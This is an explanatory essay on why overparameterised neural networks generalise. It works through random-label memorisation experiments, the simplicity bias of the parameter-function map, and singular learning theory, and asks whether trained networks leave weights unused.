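# Neural network priors and the claim that well-trained networks waste little capacity

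## What the claim says and the puzzle behind it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and a network may have anywhere from a few dozen to many billions of them. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples with known answers. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates each change from a small random batch of examples, because using the whole set at every step would take too long.

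A network can have a low training loss without generalising, which means being right about cases outside its training data. Researchers check for generalisation on a test set that they have held back. Isola (2024), in *Lecture 6* of an MIT course on deep learning, illustrates the problem with a filing cabinet that stores every training example with its answer. The cabinet is perfect on any question already on file and useless on all others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), a philosophical study of the subject, defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a learner's error rate on its training examples and its probability of error on a new case from the same source. The cabinet's gap is about as large as it can be.

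Large networks have ample room to store answers individually. The claim is that they mostly don't, because a good built-in preference among solutions leads them to compact general procedures, so a well-trained network wastes little of its capacity.

### Networks that fit random labels

The classical explanation of generalisation is based on counting the functions a learner can choose from. Any candidate function may fit the training examples by luck and be wrong everywhere else. Such lucky fits become more common as the set of candidates grows, and less common with more data. Theorists have proved that a good score on the training examples reliably indicates good performance on new ones if the set is small, or at least not rich enough to match every possible labelling of the data.

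Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, checked whether working networks meet that condition. They took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and gave every training photograph a random label, so a frog might be labelled a ship. Since no rule connects such labels to the pictures, a learner can only memorize them one by one. They kept the network, its size and the SGD settings the same. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test photographs, about what guessing gives. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but scored between about 86% and 89% on the test.

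Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks also fitted the training data when the experimenters replaced the images with random noise. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million training images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network got 95.20% of the random labels right without being tuned for the task.

Four designs appear side by side in their CIFAR10 results, here without the usual aids against overfitting:

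| Network | Weights | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

All four networks memorise almost perfectly, yet their test scores differ by up to 35 points. The plain network with three hidden layers has the most weights and does far worse than Inception, so neither the number of weights nor the ability to memorise predicts which network will do well on new photographs. The results for the small Inception are even stronger evidence against any measure that depends on the network alone, because such a measure has a single value for that network, which would have to account for both a test score near 86%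 and one near 10%. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of the richness of a set of functions, is the average score that the best function in the set achieves on random labels of plus or minus one. This is nearly what the experiment measures, and a value close to the maximum of 1 makes the classical guarantee uninformative.

The classical theory does not apply even if we count only the functions that SGD can reach. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if this smaller set were limited enough for the theory to apply, the networks would have made many training errors on the random labels, and they made hardly any. They also give a more general argument. Suppose chance decides some labels, so that even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of fresh cases. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero and a true error of at least q, so the gap between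 them is at least q, however much data it gets. No theorem that guarantees that the gap shrinks toward zero can cover such a network. The classical theorems remain true, but these networks do not meet their conditions.

Techniques for reducing overfitting do not explain the difference either. Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (the random silencing of units during training) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, such as crops). Test accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

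They also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can memorize any assignment of answers to n examples of d input numbers each. The construction uses d weights to place the examples along a line so that no two share a spot. It uses n more to place a hinge just before each example. A hinge is a unit whose output is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. The last n weights set the slopes. Each hinge affects only the examples beyond it, so one can get the answers right one at a time, from left to right. For CIFAR10 as the experimenters cropped it, with 50,000 pictures of 2,352 numbers each, this comes to 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of what the small Inception has. So a shortage of weights can hardly be what kept Inception from simply memorizing the true labels.

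Here, capacity means the most information, in bits, that training can make a network store about random data. A random choice among ten labels carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 random labels carry about 166,000 bits. The small Inception has at least that much capacity, or roughly a tenth of a bit per weight. Its capacity may be much higher, because the experiment did not reach its limit.

A variant of the experiment shows that the same network can both memorise and generalise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training example. Their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%, the error rate expected from guessing. At intermediate shares, the networks learned whatever regularity was left in the data and memorised the rest.

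### The argument in four premises

If a network can fit its examples perfectly by memorising them, something other than the fit must explain why it so often finds a solution that generalises. The claim that well-trained networks waste little capacity builds on one popular answer. No single text appears to state the whole argument, which combines ideas from several authors, not all of whom would accept the conclusion. The argument runs as follows.

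1. The training data leave the function open. Many functions fit the same examples and disagree elsewhere, so the outcome depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over another when both fit the data.
2. The inductive bias of neural networks favours simple functions.
3. On structured data, the simplest adequate function is one that a general algorithm computes, meaning a procedure inside the network that gives correct answers on cases outside the training data. Stored cases, input-answer pairs that the weights hold one by one, do not compute it.
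4. The algorithm needs fewer weights than the cases it replaces, and training puts the freed weights to use.

From these it would follow that little of a well-trained network's capacity goes to waste.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with linear models. When such a model has at least as many weights as examples, infinitely many settings of the weights can fit the data exactly, and some of them are worthless on new cases. Of the settings that fit, SGD started from zero finds the one whose weights have the smallest overall size, or norm. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) starts from the computer scientist David Wolpert's theorem that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. A method can therefore do well only if it has a bias that suits the problems it is used on.

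Many researchers accept Premise 2, but they do not all mean the same thing by "simple". Sterkenburg and colleagues quote the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, for whom the right choice is the smoothest function that fits the data, and Andrew Gordon Wilson, who writes of a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of the function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that the map from weights to functions is exponentially biased towards functions with short descriptions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, attribute generalisation to that kind of bias combined with structured data. But Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller norm did not go with better predictions. On handwritten digits, preparing the images differently raised the norm of the solution from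 about 220 to 390 and halved the test error. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias*, also identify tasks for which the simplicity bias of standard networks is not the best.

Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that even if premise 2 is right, it does not follow that a bias towards simple functions is a good bias. Classical theory had a theorem that connected a small set of functions with a small generalisation gap. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function, and they suspect that arguments now rely on the word "simplicity" where they once relied on the theorem. The nearest candidates are guarantees that become tight when a trained network compresses well, but these still depend on an assumption that the data have structure.

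That assumption is in premise 3 of the argument above, in the words "on structured data". Goldblum and colleagues give some reason to accept it. They point out that the datasets people care about compress very well, whereas almost any dataset drawn uniformly at random would resist compression. But compressible data only make it likely that some short description exists. They do not show that a trained network contains a corresponding algorithm, because a function specifies only which outputs go with which inputs, while an algorithm is a particular way of computing those outputs. For that further step, the argument relies on people who have theorized about the inside of networks or examined it. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits*, holds that SGD strengthens the parts of a network that serve many training examples at the expense of parts that serve only one.

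The first half of premise 4 comes from the same post, which gives a toy case where one component does the work of two. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, comments under the post that memorising is a complicated program that takes many parameters. The second half of premise 4, that training puts the freed weights to use, is the least supported part of the argument. None of the authors above defends it, and premises 1 to 3 could all be true of a network in which most weights are unused.

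### Three senses of waste

People who call a network wasteful may mean any of three things. *Unused capacity* consists of weights, or digits of precision in weights, that one could remove without changing what the network does. *Capacity spent on cases* consists of weights that store individual cases that a rule could cover. Storing a table of capital cities is not wasteful in this sense, because no rule gives a country's capital. *Avoidable loss* is the gap between a network's error and the lowest error that a network of its size could reach.

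Suppose two toy networks are each meant to double a whole number from 1 to 10. Each has ten hidden units, with one incoming and one outgoing weight per unit, for a total of twenty weights. In network A, one unit multiplies by 2 and the other nine have weights of zero. A also doubles 11 and 4,000 correctly, and nine tenths of its capacity is unused. In network B, each unit responds only to the number that matches its incoming weight, and its outgoing weight is the stored answer, such as 14 for 7 or 16 for 8. Deleting any unit of B makes one answer wrong, so B has no unused capacity, but it uses all its weights on cases that one rule would cover. Both networks are perfect on the numbers from 1 to 10. If the test includes 11, B also has avoidable loss, since A shows that twenty weights are enough to get it right. An engineer who chose the network with fewer deletable units would therefore choose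 B, even though A is better.

People have made all three complaints about real networks. *Addendum to the Surprising Parameter Efficiency of Vision Models* (Millidge, 2024) discusses avoidable loss. By then, language models with 7 billion weights or fewer appeared to outperform much larger models from 2022 and early 2023, such as GPT-3. Millidge's main explanation is that the older models were trained on much too little text for their size. The post gives no measurements, but if the explanation is right, the weights of those models may all have been in use and still have stored much less than they could.

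A reader's comment under *The surprising parameter efficiency of vision models*, the essay Millidge was adding to, comes closer to the complaint about stored cases. The commenter thinks it obvious that large language models have internalised actual algorithms, which grants much of premise 3, but suspects that an enormous share of their parameters store knowledge that adds nothing to what the models can do. This fits the definition of capacity used on cases if a rule could have produced the knowledge. But if the knowledge consists of unconnected facts, a model can only have them by storing them, and the commenter is objecting to the choice of training data.

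The *'NN sparsity' directory*, a page on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, puts the opposing view most bluntly. It describes neural networks as having "orders of magnitude more parameters than necessary" for the problems they are trained on, and cites as proof a long list of papers that report making networks smaller or more efficient. These results conflict only with the second half of premise 4. They fit premises 1 to 3 rather well, because a large network that implements a compact algorithm would have many parameters to delete.

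However, according to the same page, the smaller networks typically cannot be trained from scratch, and a common guess is that extra weights give gradient descent more ways around obstacles, making it less likely to get stuck at a bad solution. If so, the surplus weights are unused capacity once training is over, but the network probably needed them to find its solution.

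## The prior over functions that a network's design creates

Researchers can test one version of premise 2, that networks favour simple functions, before any training. A network's design fixes how many units it has and how they connect. Each random draw of the weights gives a network that computes some function, and different draws sometimes give the same function. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. It depends on the design and the distribution the weights are drawn from, but not on training data.

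*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses the term "parameter-function map" for the mapping from each setting of the weights to the function it produces. Many settings produce the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs. P(f) is the total probability of all the settings that produce f.

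Estimating P(f) means counting how often each function appears. This is easiest with Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Two inputs have four possible combinations, 00, 01, 10 and 11, so a function can be written as a four-bit string by listing its outputs in that order. For example, 0110 is the function that outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a 128-bit string, and there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, such functions.

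### Complexity as the length of a description

For a Boolean function, the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that prints its string of answers. A short program can print 128 zeros, but a string of 128 coin flips usually needs a program that contains the whole string. This is because there are 2^128 strings of this length but fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a description that saves more than ten bits. By the same reasoning, the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so almost all functions are close to the maximum complexity.

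No general procedure can calculate K, because it would have to work out which programs ever finish running. K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it may well exceed 128 bits.

Experimenters therefore use a computable stand-in, Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from file compression. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into "words", each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. Repetitive strings have few words because long stretches repeat earlier ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues count the words reading the string forwards and backwards, average the two counts, and multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is 7 for 128 bits. The alternating string 0101... has three words, a 0, a 1 and one long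 repetition, so its complexity is 3 × 7 = 21. Constant strings get the lowest value, 7. The measure misses some regularities. For example, it rates the digits of π as complex, although a short program can print them.

### Why random weights can favour short descriptions

Suppose a machine reads 20 random bits and outputs a function. If the first five bits are all 0, it ignores the other fifteen and outputs the function that always returns 0. This function has probability 2^−5, or one in 32. Another function appears only if all 20 bits have exactly the right values, so its probability is 2^−20, or about one in a million. The first function is more likely because its other fifteen bits can take any values, so 32,768 different inputs produce it. The machine favors the simpler function even though nobody designed it to, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

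The mathematician Ray Solomonoff studied the general case, in which a universal computer runs a random program. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the probability of an output x is at least 2^−K(x) and at most a constant times that, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x (recounted in Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*). On a universal computer, then, an output is probable if and only if it has a short description.

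A neural network is not a universal computer, and for the parameter-function map only half of Levin's result carries over. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is a computable approximation such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The case a = 1 shows most easily why such a bound holds. If a function has probability p, at most 1/p functions can be as probable or more so, because the probabilities sum to 1, so about log2(1/p) bits are enough to give the function's place in a list ordered by probability. Anyone with a description of the network could in principle compute that list. The function therefore has a description of about log2(1/p) bits plus the bits that describe the network, so a function without a short description cannot be very probable.

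This reasoning is only useful if the description of the network is short compared with that of a typical function. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that the recipe for a network (read the weights, put them in place, run every possible input) needs a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the number of inputs n, while a typical function needs 2^n bits. The condition therefore holds for large n. It is much less clear that it holds at seven inputs, where a typical function needs 128 bits, so experiments have to show whether the bound is useful there. The other conditions are that there are many functions and far more weight settings than functions, that the map from weights to functions is nonlinear, and that it does not mostly produce outputs that only look random, as the digits of π do. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider this last condition the least understood.

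The bound can hold without any bias, since a map that made all functions equally likely would also satisfy it. It also allows some simple functions to be rare, since their short descriptions may correspond to very unusual weights. Mingard and colleagues found one such function with five inputs. Its string is 1001 repeated eight times, which means it outputs 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal, and it never appeared in 10^8 random draws. They say such exceptions can take up only a small part of the total probability. But a given network may still hardly ever produce a rule that is short in English or in a programming language.

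### A hundred million random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a network with seven Boolean inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each (a ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged). They checked that the network could express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. Then they counted how often each function appeared in 10^8 draws and plotted its frequency against its Lempel-Ziv complexity.

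If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10^8 draws would be less than one in 10^22. But many functions recurred, some very often, and every function that appeared frequently had low complexity. Drawing the weights from a bell curve or uniformly from a fixed range, with several different spreads, produced similar curves.

They also ranked the functions by frequency, in one case using 10^10 draws. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, on which the probability of an item is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words in a language. Since the probabilities of all 2^128 functions must add up to 1, the law here becomes

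P(f) = 1/(88.7 × rank of f)

which has no adjustable numbers, because 88.7 is simply the natural logarithm of 2^128. On this formula the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89, and the probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. The experiment could only observe the first eight to ten of these. For the great majority of functions, which no one will ever see in a random draw, the law is an extrapolation.

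The paper also tested a network closer to practical use, with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image. It treated the labels that the network gives to 1,000 photographs from CIFAR10 as the network's function, and sampled 250 sets of weights. No labelling would come up often enough to estimate its probability by counting, so the paper estimated the probabilities from a formula for infinitely wide networks. More probable labellings were again simpler, in that fewer inputs had a close neighbour with a different label.

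The prior also gives a guarantee about new cases, through what is known as a PAC-Bayes theorem. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights get all m training labels right by chance, and consider a learner that picks among the functions that fit the training data in proportion to their prior probability. For large m, the theorem roughly limits the learner's error by

−ln(1 − error) ≤ ln(1/P(U))/m

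If the two-class labels produced by random networks were like coin flips, P(U) would be 2^−m and the theorem would only guarantee an error of at most 50%, which is no better than guessing. The guarantee improves as P(U) rises above 2^−m. The experiments used three image sets, with the ten classes of each grouped into two, and trained a convolutional network on 10,000 examples from each set. The last column of the table converts the guarantee into the average number of bits needed to encode each label under the prior, where a coin flip needs 1.

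| Images | Measured error | Guaranteed maximum | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.3% | 13.4% | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% | 0.28 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 32.0% | 48.5% | 0.96 |

For digits and clothing, the random networks match the true labels much better than coin flips do. For photographs, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Replacing more of the true labels with random ones lowered P(U) by many orders of magnitude, because a random labelling takes up a far smaller part of a network's weight space than the true one. The measured errors also rose, as Zhang and colleagues had seen earlier. The guarantee assumes that training picks functions in proportion to the prior, which is at best approximately true of gradient descent.

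### How strong the bias has to be

Even if a prior makes each simple function far more likely than each complex one, a random network can still be more likely to compute a complex function, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so if each has probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 120. If the probability falls a little more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), each function of complexity 120 is still much less likely than each function of complexity 20, but together the functions of complexity 120 are 2^10, or about a thousand, times as likely. With 2^(−0.5K), the factor is about 10^15.

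Mingard and colleagues found a way to reduce the bias, which earlier work had lacked. They used networks of ten layers of 40 units with the tanh function, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. When the initial weights of a deep tanh network are small, different inputs become more alike with each layer. When the weights are large, inputs grow further apart with each layer until even similar ones produce unrelated outputs, which researchers call the chaotic regime. The 2023 preprint shows that all functions are equally likely in an infinitely deep and wide network with infinitely large weights. Networks of ReLU units do not become chaotic in the same way, and their bias hardly changes with the size of the weights.

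The experiment again used seven inputs and 10^8 draws, but varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8. At 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network, and the total probability at each level of complexity was nearly flat, as the cancellation predicts. At 8, the simplest functions were still an estimated 10^25 times as likely as the average function. The average probability is 2^−128, however, so each of the simplest functions had only about 3 chances in 10^14 of being drawn. A random draw from this network almost always gave a complex function.

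To see how this affects learning, they trained both networks on 64 of the 128 cases until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. Any such training set is consistent with 2^64 functions, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. The network with small initial weights did well when the target function was simple, and usually found a function somewhat simpler than the target. The chaotic network made significantly more errors on simple targets and tended to find functions more complex than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

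Another experiment connects the prior with the classical theory of counting functions. The researchers discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity and gave the learners 100 of the 128 cases. As the limit rose and let in more functions, the random learner's error grew linearly, as expected from a classical theorem. The error of the network with small weights hardly changed once the limit had passed the complexity of the target. In 10,000 runs, this network never produced a function with a complexity above about 70, although such functions were available. Its prior limited error as a restricted set of functions does in the classical account, but without making any function impossible to learn.

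Larger initial weights may also change how gradient descent proceeds, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the prior. But the main difference between the trained networks could be predicted from their priors alone, by multiplying the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training cases. This makes the prior a more plausible cause than a change in gradient descent.

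The evidence from images is more limited. Mingard and colleagues trained plain tanh networks, with 200 units per layer, on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR10 photographs. Errors on new images increased with the size of the initial weights and with the number of layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. For the digits, they also drew 20,000 random networks and found that larger weights shifted the prior towards complex labellings. When they randomised a quarter or half of the digit labels, the chaotic networks' disadvantage shrank. These results resemble the Boolean ones, but the systems were too big for the researchers to compute the prediction that had worked for seven inputs.

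### A preferred complexity that need not be low

The chaotic networks already show that not all neural networks are biased towards simplicity. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) argues this more generally from untrained networks of several designs, each of which was biased towards a particular level of complexity. Common components, such as ReLU units and the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, keep that level low. Networks built with other components can have random functions that are typically complex. On this view, standard designs succeed partly because engineers settled on components biased towards a level of complexity that suits common tasks.

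The bound on P(f) is compatible with this because it limits the probability of each function separately. A network can assign a tiny probability to every complex function and still produce a complex one nearly every time, since there are so many of them. For premise 2, the typical function matters as much as the most probable one, and the bound does not show how complex the typical function is.

Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, uses Zipf's law as a general statement of how strong the bias should be. The law is closely related to the 2^−K rule. If about 2^K functions have complexity K or less, a function of complexity K has a rank near 2^K, and one over its rank is about 2^−K. Under Zipf's law, every doubling of the rank receives the same share of the total probability. With seven inputs there are 128 doublings, so each gets 1/128, whether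 it covers ranks 1,000 to 2,000 or ranks 10^30 to 2 × 10^30.

Mingard reports that the law holds for the initial prior of networks that learn well, and offers a proof that a prior of this form is necessary for efficient learning. If probability were instead inversely proportional to the square of the rank, the ten most probable functions would hold 94% of it, and the network would have great trouble learning anything else. If it were inversely proportional to the square root, the last ten doublings of rank would hold 97%, and the network would nearly always produce one of the vast number of functions at the bottom of the list. The thesis lists the paper behind this part as unpublished, so the proof has had less scrutiny than the Boolean experiments.

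Zipf's law describes how steeply probability falls with rank, but not which functions rank highest. Two designs could both follow the law but order the functions differently, so a network whose prior follows it can still be poorly suited to a particular task. Even the network with small initial weights can do worse than chance on parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Mingard and colleagues see this as offsetting the network's good results on simple functions, in line with Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem.

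### From seven inputs to large models

The referees for the 2025 article disagreed about how much these experiments show about large networks. In its *Peer Review File*, one referee calls the setting of seven inputs and ten narrow layers "extremely unrealistic" and suggests a title that would limit the claim to networks of that size. The authors reply that nothing fundamental changes in bigger networks, and that calculations for infinitely wide ones give very similar results. They compare their network to the simplified models physicists use to study magnets. A second referee supports them and likes that the problem is small enough to control.

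The reply addresses the width of the network well but not the number of inputs, which seems to be the greater obstacle. In the main learning experiment, the network was trained on half of all possible inputs, whereas an image classifier is trained on a tiny fraction of all possible photographs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word after any text, and no one can list such functions or count how often they recur. Even for CIFAR10, the "function" in these studies is only a list of labels for a fixed sample of images, so its complexity may differ a good deal from that of the network's behaviour on photographs in general.

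Some evidence extends to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), cited by Mingard and colleagues, measured sensitivity, meaning how readily a function's output changes when one input does. They found that transformers with random weights tend to compute less sensitive functions than those chosen at random. *Neural Redshift* likewise concludes that transformers inherit their preferred complexity from their components. These results make it likely that transformers start with the same general kind of bias as plain networks. But they concern small or untrained networks, and a trained language model's weights are the product of an enormous amount of data.

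In their Boolean studies, Mingard and colleagues claim to explain only why networks with so much capacity generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others. The second question also matters, since the networks that Zhang and colleagues compared differed widely in how well they classified new photographs. For models like GPT-4, Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress probably comes from biases that the training procedure adds to the initial simplicity bias.

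## Different meanings of simplicity, and why simple solutions leave weights unused

The Boolean experiments measured a function's simplicity by the length of its description. Simplicity can be measured in several ways, and premise 2, that networks favour simple functions, means something different under each. Program length, or Kolmogorov complexity K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes the function f. Running time is the number of steps a program takes to compute it. Circuit size is the number of elementary operations, or gates, needed to compute it for inputs of a given length. Weight norm is the overall size of the weights in a network that computes it. Frequency is how fast the output changes as the input changes, so a low-frequency function gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

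### Where the measures disagree

A program that scrambles its input by a fixed rule a billion times can be written in a few lines, but unless the rule has a shortcut, computing the answer takes all billion rounds. A network with a hundred layers performs only about a hundred steps in sequence. It could store a table of answers for very short inputs, but no setting of its weights would let it compute the answers for long ones. A list of random answers is the opposite case, since no short program can produce it but looking up an entry is quick.

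Parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is odd or even, is simple by three of the measures. A short program can compute it in one pass over the input, and 999 two-input gates are enough for 1,000 bits. But flipping any bit changes the answer, so its frequency is as high as possible. Hahn and Rofin, in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), proved that transformer weights that produce such a sensitive function on long inputs must be brittle, meaning that small changes to them usually give a much less sensitive function.

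*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) defines the sensitivity of an input as the number of single-bit flips that would change the output. When inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs with low sensitivity. Functions with hardly any inputs of sensitivity zero therefore have a prior probability of exactly zero, even if some weights compute them. Parity is one such function. Another is the function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. This function needs no gates, and its average sensitivity is only 1. Majority, which asks whether there are more 1s than 0s, has a higher average sensitivity, but most of its inputs are far enough from a tie that flipping one bit doesn't change the output, and transformers learned it reliably.

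These proofs require one set of weights to work at every input length with a fixed margin of confidence, so they don't rule out learning the first-bit function on short inputs. But they show that neither a short program nor low average sensitivity is enough for a transformer's prior to include a function.

One problem with weight norm is that networks can compute the same function with different norms. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the norm but not the function. The norm becomes a property of the function only if we take the smallest norm among all weight settings that compute it.

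### Measuring how far the weights are free to vary

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures simplicity by degeneracy. A degeneracy is a direction in which the weights can change without changing the function. For example, if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value.

Near a given solution, the share of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it into a complexity measure for individual trained networks.

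With a single weight w and a loss of w², the settings within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε. Their share is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. Each further weight with its own squared term in the loss adds another 1/2, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum and gives 1/4. So 2λ is roughly the number of weights the solution depends on. Unlike the norm, λ doesn't change if we smoothly rescale the weights, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains.

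The toy networks that double a number show how low λ can be. In network A, each of the ten units multiplies the input by its two weights, and the network adds up the results. The network doubles its input whenever the ten products of weights sum to 2. This is one equation in twenty unknowns, so λ is 1/2. If all twenty weights had to take exact values, λ would be 10. Network B, which stores ten separate answers, has a much higher λ because all its weights matter.

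A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and multiplies it by the probability that the setting gave to each observed answer. After n examples, the total probability near a solution is about e^(−cost), where

cost ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the loss per example and the logarithm is natural. The first term is the penalty for wrong predictions. The second term arises because n examples can only distinguish settings whose losses differ by more than about 1/n. The share of settings whose loss is within 1/n of the solution's is about (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

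Suppose a rule has λ = 50 and gets a few exceptions wrong, so L = 0.01. A table of all possible questions has λ = 500 and L = 0.

| Examples (n) | Cost of the rule | Cost of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 355 | 3,454 |
| 10,000 | 561 | 4,605 |
| 100,000 | 1,576 | 5,756 |
| 600,000 | 6,665 | 6,652 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 6,908 |

The rule is preferred until n is about 600,000. Beyond that, its accumulated errors outweigh the table's extra complexity. The table can keep L = 0 with a fixed λ only because the set of questions is finite. If new questions kept arriving, it would have to grow or give wrong answers. A rule without exceptions would be preferred at every n, because when losses are equal, the solution with the lower λ is preferred. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection.

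The learning coefficient can also distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function, which P(f), the prior over functions, cannot do. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows that, for Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer), two algorithms with identical outputs can have different local geometry, so a Bayesian learner may favour one over the other. This is useful for premise 3, which concerns the algorithm inside a network, but it doesn't establish that general algorithms always have the lower λ.

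### The learning coefficient and compressed size

If many nearby settings work equally well, a rough description of the weights is enough. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, made this exact. They imagine a sender who first transmits a network's weights and then the data, encoded with that network's predictions. They prove that some code of this kind needs only about λ log n more than a code built from the true source of the data. A less formal argument gives the precision that each of d weights needs if rounding is to raise the loss by no more than ε:

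bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log2(1/ε)

They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and published training checkpoints. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ (R² of 0.98, with some checkpoints left out of the fit). But the formula predicts that the logarithm of that number rises linearly, so the experiment supports the general link better than the exact equation.

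The estimates are a bigger problem. They are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. Taken literally, the formula would then imply that the largest model needs less than a millionth of a bit per weight. The usual estimator moves the weights randomly near the solution and records how much the loss rises, but *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that this sampling is not guaranteed to converge. Exact values are known for only a few kinds of model, such as deep networks without nonlinear units. Even for three-layer networks, known upper bounds can be far from the true value, according to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). The estimates are therefore more trustworthy for comparing checkpoints of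 one model than for counting the weights it uses.

### Why a simplicity prior predicts unused capacity

A function gets a large share of the prior only if much of the network can vary without changing the function, like the fifteen bits that the 20-bit machine ignored. On this account, a solution is simpler the more of the network's capacity it leaves unused. This is a problem for the argument that well-trained networks waste little capacity because their solutions are simple.

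Premise 1, that many functions fit the data, matters most when the network is large for its task. A Bayesian learner then puts most of its probability on the solutions that constrain the fewest weights, so the bias towards simplicity in premise 2 leads it to the solutions with the most unused capacity.

According to premise 3 and the first half of premise 4, a general algorithm replaces stored cases and needs fewer weights. Going from network B to network A is such a change. It eliminates the capacity wasted on storing cases, but the freed weights then go unused, which is also waste.

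The second half of premise 4, that training puts the freed weights to use, needs a separate justification, which the nL term can provide. Suppose the data contain another regularity, and learning it would raise λ by 10 and lower the loss by 0.001 per example. The reduction in nL outweighs the increase in λ log n once 0.001n exceeds 10 log n, at about 117,000 examples. A rich dataset may contain many such regularities, and a learner would pick up more of them as n grows, until it ran out of weights. If the task is only to double a number, there is no second regularity to learn, so a billion more examples would leave the other weights idle. Whether a network ends up using all its weights depends on how much learnable structure the data contain relative to the network's size, which none of the four premises covers.

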